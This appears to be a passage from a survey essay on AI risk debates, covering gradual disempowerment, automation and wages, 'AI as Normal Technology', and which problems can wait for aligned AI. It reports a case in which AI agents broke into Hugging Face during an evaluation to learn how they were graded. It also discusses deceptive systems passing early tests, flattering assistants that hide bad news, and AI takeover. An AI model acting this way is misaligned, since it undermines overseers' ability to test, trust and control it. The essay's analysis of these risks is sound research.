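Jones's economic problem is how people would keep any leverage once AI produces all the wealth. The usual answer is a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Jones thinks most proposals for one don't explain why a government would go on paying people who have nothing to offer in return. He also thinks most of them leave out people in other countries. The United States might pay its own citizens out of the profits of American AI companies, but it would be hard to persuade it to pay people in Russia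 and China too. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxes its AI companies heavily to fund such payments could fall behind one that does not.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) supports the point about borders with a computer model of an automating economy in which the lasting profit from AI takes the form of licence fees paid to foreign owners. In the model, company taxes, robot taxes and taxes on computing largely miss these fees. A tax collected in the country where customers use the AI reaches them, so a government that imports AI need not depend on charity from abroad. Without such a tax, ownership of the country's capital gradually moves abroad. A weak country might still find it hard to tax companies that a powerful government protects.

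Jones's argument shows that basic income would be incomplete, but he does not claim that it would be useless. The payments could keep people out of poverty while they lasted, but people could rely on them only if they had some power to stop a later government from cutting them.

### Will human work lose its value?

All these arguments assume that human work will lose most of its value. Matthew Barnett, a researcher whom Drago and Laine quote, guesses that wages have about a one-in-three chance of falling below what people need to live on before 2045, and a two-in-three chance before 2125. Wages could fall because AI could add an enormous amount of labour to the economy without adding enough machines and buildings for it to use, which would make each extra worker, human or artificial, worth less. Land is also limited, so its owners could take a growing share of what everyone else produces.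 In addition, AI systems can work for less than a person needs to spend on food.

Wages do better in other models. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) uses tax and economic data from the 27 European Union countries. In its baseline, automation raises output and wages but lowers workers' share of income. The baseline assumes that investors will supply as much capital as firms want without charging more for it, which removes the shortage that worries Barnett.

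Wages can rise while workers' share of the economy shrinks. In a hypothetical economy, ten people produce 100 units a year. Each earns a wage of 6, and one of them also owns all the machines and receives the remaining 40. The nine who own nothing get 54 units, or 54 per cent of the total. AI then triples output to 300, and each wage rises to 9. The nine earn 50 per cent more, but their 81 units are only 27 per cent of the total. They can buy more than before, but they have half their former weight as customers, donors and taxpayers.

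However, people can have leverage beyond their income. If they still do some job that everything else depends on, they can stop production by refusing to do it, even if their wages are a small part of the economy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares economies in which AI fully automates some or all essential tasks, and allows that physical work may take longer to automate than mental work. The calculation about the strike applies fully only when AI can do every essential task.

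People may also prefer humans in some jobs, such as teaching and politics. Drago and Laine accept that parents will want human teachers, but doubt that anyone will have a reason to fund the schools. That doubt is too strong, since parents who own shares could pay the fees and voters could demand public funding. The surviving jobs would then depend on property and votes, which are the subject of the next reply.

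### Could owners and voters protect themselves?

The fullest reply to Kulveit and colleagues is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published in August 2025 by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that AI systems do not own anything by default, so the income they produce would go to the human owners of capital. Those owners could have AI invest the money for them. Even if the law let AI systems earn wages, they are easy to copy, and competition among the copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, while governments could tax whatever was left.

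He also points out that competition does not force owners to give up their property. An investor can let AI make every decision without checking in and still keep the profits. In the ten-person economy, people still receive all 300 units after automation.

This is a good answer to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose its economic power. It is much less reassuring about the nine people who own nothing, and Davidson agrees that economic power would probably become very concentrated. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption has the same limit. Small shareholders might also struggle to keep their place in a fast-changing economy if the most valuable new companies never sold shares to the public.

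People without property would have to rely on their votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law article, points out that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI, and suggests that governments could focus redistribution on those who lose their jobs. State pensions show that relying on votes can work. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, but governments keep paying them for decades, largely because they vote. However, pensioners paid in earlier and have children who still work and pay taxes, advantages that a whole country without work would lack.

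Norway is an encouraging case too. It had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Yet Norway gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from other sources, so it does not show what happens when a democracy hardly needs its taxpayers. Votes offer real protection in a country that has strong institutions and can tax AI, but little in a dictatorship, and less than they seem to in a country that imports its AI and cannot tax the owners.

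### Would honest advisers be enough?

If people have aligned AI, they can ask it what will happen to them. Davidson therefore finds it very hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China, or the heads of the leading AI companies, could lose power by accident. An honest AI adviser far more intelligent than they are would warn them that they were on course to lose it. Perhaps a few dozen people would have to agree to change course. They would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and AI could help them negotiate.

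This reply is convincing for those few dozen people. Ordinary citizens could receive the same warning and be unable to act on it, just as an employee may know that redundancies are coming and be unable to prevent them. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that companies, ministries and other organisations deploy most AI, so much of it would be loyal to those organisations. An organisation that fears a rival can act against the interests of nearly everyone in it.

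People may also not want honest advice. Davidson raises this himself, to make the strongest case he can against his own view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival countries, with hundreds of other firms adapting their models for customers. Many customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers. They take warnings from people with more truthful AI as an attack on their status. Some come to think that AI has a right to spend resources on its own projects, even worthless ones. The cautious minority start fewer companies and control less of the economy each year. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected.

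An assistant that does what its user wants will also withhold bad news from a user who doesn't want to hear it. Developers could build assistants that tell people the truth about their long-term interests anyway, but those assistants would be less obedient and perhaps harder to sell.

### Does the scenario need misaligned AI after all?

Davidson's main objection is that convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in charge. His own strongest version of the scenario relies on misaligned AI, because the systems have drifted away from what people really want, although none is trying to seize power. He can imagine everyone losing power even though researchers have solved alignment, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

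He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. He expects millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. Systems aligned well enough to help would improve their successors, which would improve theirs in turn. If the systems sabotaged the work instead, the problem would be the familiar one of hostile AI. The argument is reasonable as long as developers want better alignment, but it is weaker if customers are happy with flattering products and companies are willing to sell them.

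Defenders of the paper reply that the dispute depends partly on what "aligned" means. If an aligned system does what all of humanity would want after careful thought, as in Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, then gradual disempowerment does require misalignment, since hardly anyone would choose it. But most technical researchers aim for a system that does what its developer or user wants, and a world full of such systems could still leave most people without influence.

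Davidson is probably right that the last few powerful people would not lose control to AI that obeyed them. The narrower danger that remains is that most people would lose their influence to a small group of owners and officials. Davidson accepts that this risk is real and differs from a deliberate seizure of power, because the group may just let markets and competition take their course. A plan that guards only against misalignment and misuse would not address this risk, since the AI would be obedient and nobody would have set out to do harm.

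### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues describe a long decline in which almost nobody fights back. The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers this the main weakness of the scenario. He thinks its feedback loops all make the problem worse, while real societies also contain forces that counteract it. People who feel that a technology is being forced on them often resist it by forming movements and demanding laws. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

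Jedlička is right that the scenario must account for this opposition. His objection makes a smooth decline less likely, but it does not show that the opposition would win. He also warns that the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause serious conflict, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail.

Opponents would also have to act with the leverage they still had. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, and a tax on AI is easier to pass while governments still depend on the people who want it. *Position* therefore urges governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive. Davidson would rather wait, because a slow problem gives people time to understand it and better AI to help them respond. His advice is sound for a country whose citizens can still vote out a government that ignores them, but risky wherever they are already losing that power.

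## The objection that ordinary economic and social harms should come first

Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, and want planners to prepare for a slower one as well. Other critics doubt that catastrophe should be the top priority. They expect AI to hurt people mainly as earlier technologies did, through lost jobs, inequality, surveillance and weakened democracy, and they want governments and researchers to deal with those harms first.

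The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, and think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

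### Why the economy might take decades to change

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods, such as large language models, from the products that companies build with them and from the adoption of those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but making a reliable product takes longer. Organisations take longer still to change how they work, and the economy changes only after they do.

Electricity followed this pattern, hardly showing up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Generative AI seemed to spread much faster, with 40 per cent of American adults using it by August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

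The need for safety slows adoption further. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its signals was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Learning from experience is also slow when mistakes are dangerous. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades because each round of practice on real roads had to be safe.

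This is a good reason to expect slow change in hospitals and courts, but a weaker one where nobody has to approve the new tool. For example, a criminal can use it to break into a computer network without getting an institution's permission or redesigning a factory.

Shah and colleagues also expect structural harms to develop slowly, and give that as a reason to leave them out of DeepMind's plan. *AI as Normal Technology* expects similarly gradual change but draws the opposite conclusion. The Industrial Revolution took decades too, and it brought harsh working conditions and exploitation. Regulation is also slow, so even a gradual harm can develop before regulators act to prevent it.

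### Accidents, races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to have more incentive to prevent accidents with some products than with others, because harm is easier to trace to a car than to a social media feed. They therefore want regulators to collect evidence early about new uses of AI.

They see no straightforward reason for countries to race to the bottom on safety, because a country that adopts unsafe AI mainly hurts its own people. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never set off an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. But their essay does not cover military AI, which is mostly what concerns Zwetsloot, Dafoe and Barak when they write about war.

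On misuse, they doubt that developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests reliably, because the harm often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A fraudster and an honest marketer might both ask for a persuasive email to an office worker, and only the fraudster knows that the email will carry a link to a fake login page. A model strict enough to refuse both would be useless to the marketer. They would therefore put the main defences at later stages of an attack, with filters that catch suspicious emails, browsers that block fake websites, and checks on people who order materials for biological weapons. DeepMind's plan relies much more on safeguards in the model itself and on limits on who may use it.

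In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, though research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They think Bostrom's paperclip machine is unlikely because organisations trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well with minor ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, for example, its owners would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

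A deceptive system could pass the early tests by behaving well until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an important engineering problem. They expect AI to help detect it and people to keep checking high-stakes decisions. However, the asteroid comparison doesn't support giving the risk low priority, because astronomers settled the question only by continuing to measure.

### Resilience or restricted access

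Narayanan and Kapoor argue that inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and the decline of the free press matter far more than the catastrophic risks if AI is a normal technology. People and organisations would cause these harms by using AI to pursue their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the harms extremely serious but unlikely to threaten human survival.

They therefore want policy to centre on resilience, meaning steps taken now to help society cope with unexpected developments. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for keeping powerful AI in few hands. They admit it might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate the market. Releasing models openly spreads useful defences but could also let out a system that nobody can control. A compromise between restricting models and releasing them may therefore satisfy neither side. Some measures, such as making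 companies more transparent, are useful in either case.

### Acemoglu on the year before AGI

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, made a different argument in *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong* (2024), an article for Project Syndicate. He thinks that people who worry about AI's values treat it too much like a person, and that what matters is who controls a technology, what they want and which rules bind them. Research on car safety, for example, would not have stopped the man who drove a car into people at a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017.

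To show that this holds even if AGI is coming, Acemoglu asks readers to suppose that it arrives in 2040 and that AI systems do not act on their own before then. In 2039 the systems are already extremely capable, but they are still controlled by people, whom he calls Corporation X. Corporation X could destroy democracy if it wanted to, and safeguards against misuse would not stop it because it controls the safeguards. It could also damage democracy without meaning to, for example by enriching its shareholders until inequality became too great for democracy to work. Competition from a rival, Corporation Y, might only make Corporation X more ruthless. Acemoglu concludes that society needs much stronger institutions to restrain technology companies, and citizens who can hold governments to account.

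This is a strong argument against relying on alignment alone. It does not show that alignment is unnecessary, because surviving Corporation X in 2039 would not protect anyone from a misaligned system in 2040. The period of purely human control may also be shorter than Acemoglu assumed, since AI systems far short of superintelligence have already acted on their own. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got onto the internet during an evaluation. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them.

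Acemoglu has since become more impressed by AI's abilities. In an August 2026 interview (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*), he rejected the idea that current models only produce plausible noise, and praised their mathematical proofs. But he saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding, and he still wanted governments to steer AI towards tools that make workers more effective. He doubted that liberal democracy could survive if more than half the population became jobless and felt dispensable.

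### Work as a safety problem

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) make the economic objection to machine-learning researchers in *Position: AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*. They call the field's work on harmful content, manipulation and existential risk "pressing" but too narrow, a position between that of critics who reject the focus on catastrophe and that of critics who want to widen it. They think the greatest immediate risk may be that AI deprives workers of their independence and economic dignity.

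Their main evidence is a 2024 study of online job advertisements by Demirci and colleagues. After ChatGPT appeared, advertisements for writing and coding work fell by 21 per cent relative to those for manual work. Advertisements for image-making jobs fell by 17 per cent after image generators arrived. In another study they cite, programmers with an AI assistant wrote code 55.8 per cent faster, which helps employers but may reduce the number of programmers they need. Students who relied on GPT-4 in practice sessions did worse at mathematics when they had to work alone.

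These findings show that AI can quickly reduce demand for particular kinds of work. They are weaker evidence about the whole labour market, because freelance sites account for a small part of it and a missing advertisement does not always mean a lost job. Hazra and colleagues also argue that automation is moving faster than society can adapt, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades. Both can be right about different occupations, since a translator may lose clients within a year while hospitals are still testing AI software.

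Hazra and colleagues propose support for displaced workers and a pro-worker approach to regulating AI worldwide. They also want AI companies to disclose their training data and pay royalties to the people whose work it contains, through collective licences like those that many musicians use. They want researchers to get better at detecting and labelling AI-generated material, and a wider range of people to help make AI policy so that companies cannot capture it. An AI laboratory could adopt some of these proposals itself, such as disclosing data and paying royalties, but most need legislation.

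### Do warnings of extinction serve the companies?

On 30 May 2023 many leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that people who control a technology usually do more harm with it than the technology does alone, and that the executives who had signed were best placed to gain wealth and power through AI. They added that the rules those executives proposed would strengthen their position further, and warned against "Prometheans" who profit from bringing people fire and expect to be trusted as the firefighters.

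Lazar and colleagues also challenged the signatories on timing. They argued that if the signatories believed current systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the executives among them should have shut down their data centres at once. If the danger depended on a future scientific advance, they argued, more urgent problems should come first. This argument overlooks a danger that is several years away but takes several years to prevent, so that work on it may have to start now.

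Since the 2023 statement, critics have continued to argue that the companies benefit. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. After another wave of warnings in September 2026, Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the discussion of AI. Acemoglu adds that talk of superintelligence attracts talent and investors.

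The critics disagree about how the companies benefit. Lazar and colleagues feared that warnings would lead to regulation that protects the largest firms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price quotes in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), claimed that warnings weaken the case for regulating the industry. Warnings might have both effects if governments license the most advanced models and neglect everyday harms, but the critics would have to show that this happened. A company can also gain from a true warning. Its interests are a good reason to examine the rules it proposes, but they are little evidence about the danger itself. Some of those giving the warning, such as Stuart Russell at Berkeley, are also academics. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect self-interest in the executives' recent calls to slow AI down, but still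 think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

### How likely must a disaster be?

Price replies to *Nature* with a rule from safety engineering: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could damage the rubber seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the actual risk nearer one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price suggests that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone.

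Unlike Bostrom's calculation about the stars, this argument doesn't depend on counting future generations. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people equals, on average, eight million deaths. Price's rule also puts the burden of proof on people who want to dismiss the danger. That could let anyone block anything by describing a terrible enough disaster. Price accepts that this is a problem when the probability is tiny, but says that the estimates for AI are far from tiny. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

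Price has a good case for studying the risk and preparing for it. But his low bar for taking a danger seriously doesn't justify every precaution, because some precautions cause harm themselves. If keeping powerful models in a few companies made a permanent dictatorship more likely, the same low bar would apply to that danger and count against the restriction.

### Do distant dangers crowd out present ones?

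Price also asks why people can't care about both kinds of risk, since the same institutions will have to regulate both. Similarly, *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects to an earlier article in which Acemoglu listed AI's present harms and told readers to stop worrying about superintelligence. The post says nobody would argue that warnings of famine in 2100 must be wrong because climate change is already causing wildfires.

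Critics can accept this and still say that attention is limited. Noema's 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argued that focusing on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, researchers and the public from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of this claim about the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to human survival, others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

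The extinction stories raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the stories rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such effect, and participants across all its groups thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

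This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes people forget about bias or lost jobs. It doesn't show whether government offices and research funders neglect present harms, because the participants could rate every risk highly without choosing between them, while a ministry with ten officials has to choose which ones to work on.

Emphasizing present harms may be the better way to win public support for regulation. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* reports that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms such as disruption to jobs.

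### What rapid progress changed

AI improved so quickly in 2025 and 2026 that some sceptics changed their minds about part of the danger. In September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while developers are building and testing a model. Their 2025 argument had relied on organisations not trusting a system until it had proved reliable, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had adopted them. They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking.

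Kapoor and Narayanan still think the case supports much of their framework. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done, so the public learned of the problem while the harm was small. Known methods of control, such as limits on what agents can reach, would have prevented the break-in. They would therefore put extra money into control rather than alignment, and make companies liable for what their agents do. This is close to DeepMind's second line of defence, which is meant to work even if training has failed. They want separate defences against specific dangers, including biological weapons and military AI, because they reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself.

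Some critics have changed their views less than others. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, wrote in October that AI's problems were widespread and multiplying but that none involved "a digital demon that kills us all". By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. They called alignment one of many defences and resilience the most neglected of them.

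Much of the remaining dispute is about whether AI will soon automate AI research and so speed up its own improvement. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams separates this claim from two others: that the process will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then transform the world within years. The 2025 essay mostly disputed the last claim, arguing that the economy would change slowly however fast AI methods improved. In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan was more careful, defending the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. Kapoor and colleagues have begun to test for such a break by asking AI agents to do open-ended research. Expert reviewers rejected the first papers the agents produced, and the team plans to repeat the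 test regularly with better models.

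## Which problems can wait for capable, aligned AI

If AI begins to speed up its own improvement, planners will have to decide which problems to work on beforehand and which to leave to the more capable AI that follows. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a speed-up is more likely than not this century, and that it could produce a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten. As they describe it, the argument for waiting is that every problem except alignment can be left to aligned superintelligence. They accept that some work can wait, but set out the conditions under which waiting fails.

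### Work that later AI would overtake

Their example of work that can wait is the manual search for new medicines, which later AI would soon overtake. But this applies to only part of medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science most, and to help less where researchers need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug trials. Regulators also work to fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A health ministry could therefore leave the search for new medicines to later AI and still have good reason to start speeding up trials and approvals now.

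In a 2014 essay, Ord gave a more general reason to wait. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, so people who start early may solve the wrong problem. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But he thought early work to choose a better direction, or to attract more people and money, could be worth ten times as much as the same work later. Money, skills and political influence remain useful whatever the danger turns out to be.

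A single problem can include both work that can wait and work that cannot. In *Is AI welfare work puntable?*, Delaney asks whether people can wait to decide how to treat AI systems that may be able to suffer. Delaney finds the case for waiting fairly compelling if people will later reflect carefully and act on their conclusions. But an AI system or a small group might take over first and make its own values permanent. Delaney therefore recommends prioritizing strategy, policy and coalition building now, and leaving most of the complicated technical and philosophical work for later.

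### When the problem comes before the help

Waiting for capable, aligned AI fails most clearly when harm arrives before the AI meant to prevent it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could happen to public debate, because AI may be able to flood a country with persuasive falsehoods well before any system can work out how to govern such persuasion.

Someone might use AI well short of superintelligence to seize complete control of a country or an AI company. That person would then control the superintelligence when it arrived, so nobody else could use it to restore the old balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before an AI takeover, because AI systems could take over more easily with the help of people who already have power. Some planners put misaligned AI first because a takeover would make all other work pointless. They should give human seizures of power at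 least as high a priority, since these could have the same effect sooner.

People can sometimes delay a problem until AI can help with it, or get that help sooner. Countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now, which would give them more time to consult superintelligence about how to share out the stars. Governments could also start removing obstacles to their own use of AI immediately. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, British and American officials working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* argues that the first big changes AI brings will affect who has power, and what tools people have, when later changes arrive.

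### Precedents and slow institutions

Rules that governments make early can last a long time. The last major international agreement on space has been in force, effectively unchanged, for nearly 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by about 2027, mainly because senior international civil servants had told them so. The negotiators may be thinking about mining asteroids, but a rule that lets whoever reaches an asteroid first keep it could later become the model for claims to other stars. Governments are also setting norms for autonomous weapons now, which could affect how many armed drones they build later.

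Setting a precedent is a weaker reason to act early on a problem than the problem arriving early, because a country that becomes strong enough may ignore the rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse think clear rules would still help. If grabbing resources plainly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could.

New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. To show the effect of moving too fast, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological progress of the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years, with everything else speeding up to match. The Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His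 brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led them to take a quite different course "filled with far more risks".

Superintelligent advisers could suggest policies in seconds, but politicians would still have to understand the options, argue and vote. Presidents and company heads also usually stay in their jobs for years, so voters and boards may choose the people who will control superintelligence before they know it is about to arrive.

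### Bargains that depend on not knowing who will win

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead, a situation philosophers call a veil of ignorance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race to superintelligence.

If the weaker side has a 20 per cent chance of winning everything, a guaranteed 20 per cent share gives it the same amount on average. The guaranteed share is worth more, however, if each extra unit of resources is worth less to a country than the one before. For example, if the value of a share is its square root, winning everything is worth 1, and a 20 per cent chance of doing so is worth 0.2. The guaranteed share is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, more than twice as much.

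The weaker side would prefer any guaranteed share above 4 per cent to a 20 per cent chance of winning everything, since √0.04 = 0.2. The stronger side would prefer any guaranteed share above 64 per cent to its 80 per cent chance, since √0.64 = 0.8. These two minimums add up to 68 per cent, which leaves 32 per cent to bargain over. But once the stronger side has won, it can keep everything, and sharing would only make it worse off.

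A ruler who mainly wants to dominate others, however, may prefer the gamble. The promise must also bind a winner who no longer needs anyone's goodwill. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this very challenging and hope that AI can help, for instance by checking whether each side keeps the promise. But that help might not be ready until one side is clearly ahead.

A small lead could also grow quickly. In another of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, two economies grow along the same curve, with size *e*<sup>*t*²</sup> at time *t*, and one of them is a single period ahead. The leader is then larger by a factor of

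*e*<sup>(*t*+1)²</sup> / *e*<sup>*t*²</sup> = *e*<sup>2*t*+1</sup>.

That makes the leader about 20 times as large at *t* = 1 and about 150 times as large at *t* = 2, even though its only advantage is its early start. With ordinary exponential growth, in which size is *e*<sup>*t*</sup>, the leader would always be about 2.7 times as large. The example leaves out the fact that countries that fall behind can copy the leader's technology, but it still shows why the weaker side may have little to bargain with if it waits.

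The same problem can arise within a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse think nearly all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain enormous power from AI, those people will have more reason to block limits on that power.

### How the chance of early arrival affects present work

*Which questions can’t we punt?*, an essay about research on AI strategy, argues for putting off as much of it as possible. The essay predicts that AI and greater public attention will increase humanity's capacity for this research 100-fold. It gives a rough guess of five years for this to happen, with a range of 1.5 to 15. An extra hour of research today might therefore be worth very little, unless people need the result before then.

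A simple calculation illustrates how much depends on timing. The numbers are not estimates of any real risk. Suppose that later AI labour leaves present work with only 1 per cent of its value, and let *p* be the chance that the problem arrives before that labour does. If the problem comes first, present work keeps all its value. Otherwise it keeps 1 per cent. On average it keeps

*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*).

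Present work keeps about 6 per cent of its value if *p* is 0.05 and about 60 per cent if *p* is 0.6. A problem would have to be about 17 times as important in the first case, and about 1.7 times as important in the second, to deserve the same extra hour of work as a problem that is certain to come before the help.

Nearly all the remaining value of present work comes from the chance that AI help arrives too late. Even if later AI made present work worthless, the results would be 5 and 60 per cent. Planners therefore gain little from arguing over how capable future AI will be, and much more from working out when its help will be available. That help could also come too late because a company keeps its best systems to itself, or because AI gets good at engineering before it gets good at policy.

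Ord's essay gives another reason to start early, which he credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt. If a danger comes sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it, so each extra hour of work will have made a bigger difference.

### Sorting five problems

The table applies these conditions to five problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss all five, but they do not list jobs among the challenges that need early work, so the jobs row is an inference from their reasoning.

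| Problem | What can wait | What cannot wait |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and income | Exact tax rates and payments for an automated economy | Support for people losing work now, and a secure claim on future gains |
| War | Rules for weapons that only very advanced technology would allow | Agreements between rivals, norms for autonomous weapons and stocks of protective equipment |
| Political power | Detailed laws for living alongside superintelligence | Limits on seizures of power, and broad access to capable AI |
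| Public reasoning | The most advanced tools for checking facts and arguments | Tools that people already know and trust |
| Space resources | Who should own which stars | An agreement not to take them before anyone has decided |

A government can correct a badly designed income payment after a year or two, when it knows more about which jobs have disappeared. But someone who loses a job now needs money now, and a very unequal distribution of property is harder to correct than a payment. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that even great abundance will be finite, so somebody will have to allocate it. If most income goes to the owners of capital and land, people without property can't catch up by working harder. Voters therefore have reason to secure a legal right to part of the gains early and settle the amount later.

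Preventing war is urgent because a war could start long before superintelligence arrives. A country that expects its rival to build an effective missile shield may want to attack while its own weapons can still get through. MacAskill and Moorhouse also calculate that ten billion insect-sized drones, more than one for every person alive, would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. Attackers can currently build and operate drone swarms much more cheaply than defenders can stop them. Later AI might design better defences, but countries would have to survive until those defences were designed and manufactured.

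Of the five problems, political power has the strongest case for early work. Someone could seize power before capable, aligned AI is available to help, the institutions that prevent this take years to build, and people will find it harder to agree on limits once they know who is likely to win. *Which questions can’t we punt?* accepts only part of this argument. It supports work now on coups that could happen soon, but sees little case for directly tackling coups that need much stronger AI. In practice, dealing with either kind would often depend on the same courts, parliaments and military rules.

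AI may harm and help public reasoning at the same time. Advertisers spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on digital persuasion, so there is already plenty of money for misleading uses of AI. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve public reasoning overall, and they cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, an effect that lasted about two months. Engineers can improve a fact-checking tool quickly, but it may need years of accurate answers before people on opposing sides of a dispute will trust it.

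*Which questions can't we punt?* lists space governance among the subjects that people will settle better with AI advice, and nobody needs to decide how to divide up the galaxies this decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry, however, that someone might claim other star systems before any rules are agreed. They calculate that launching ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less energy than the sun emits in a minute. They also think that settlers could defend a star system more easily than rivals could attack it, so the first claims might be permanent. One remedy would be to require broad international consent for any mission beyond the solar system. Countries would give up almost nothing by agreeing to this now, because none of them can yet send settlers or probes to claim another star system.

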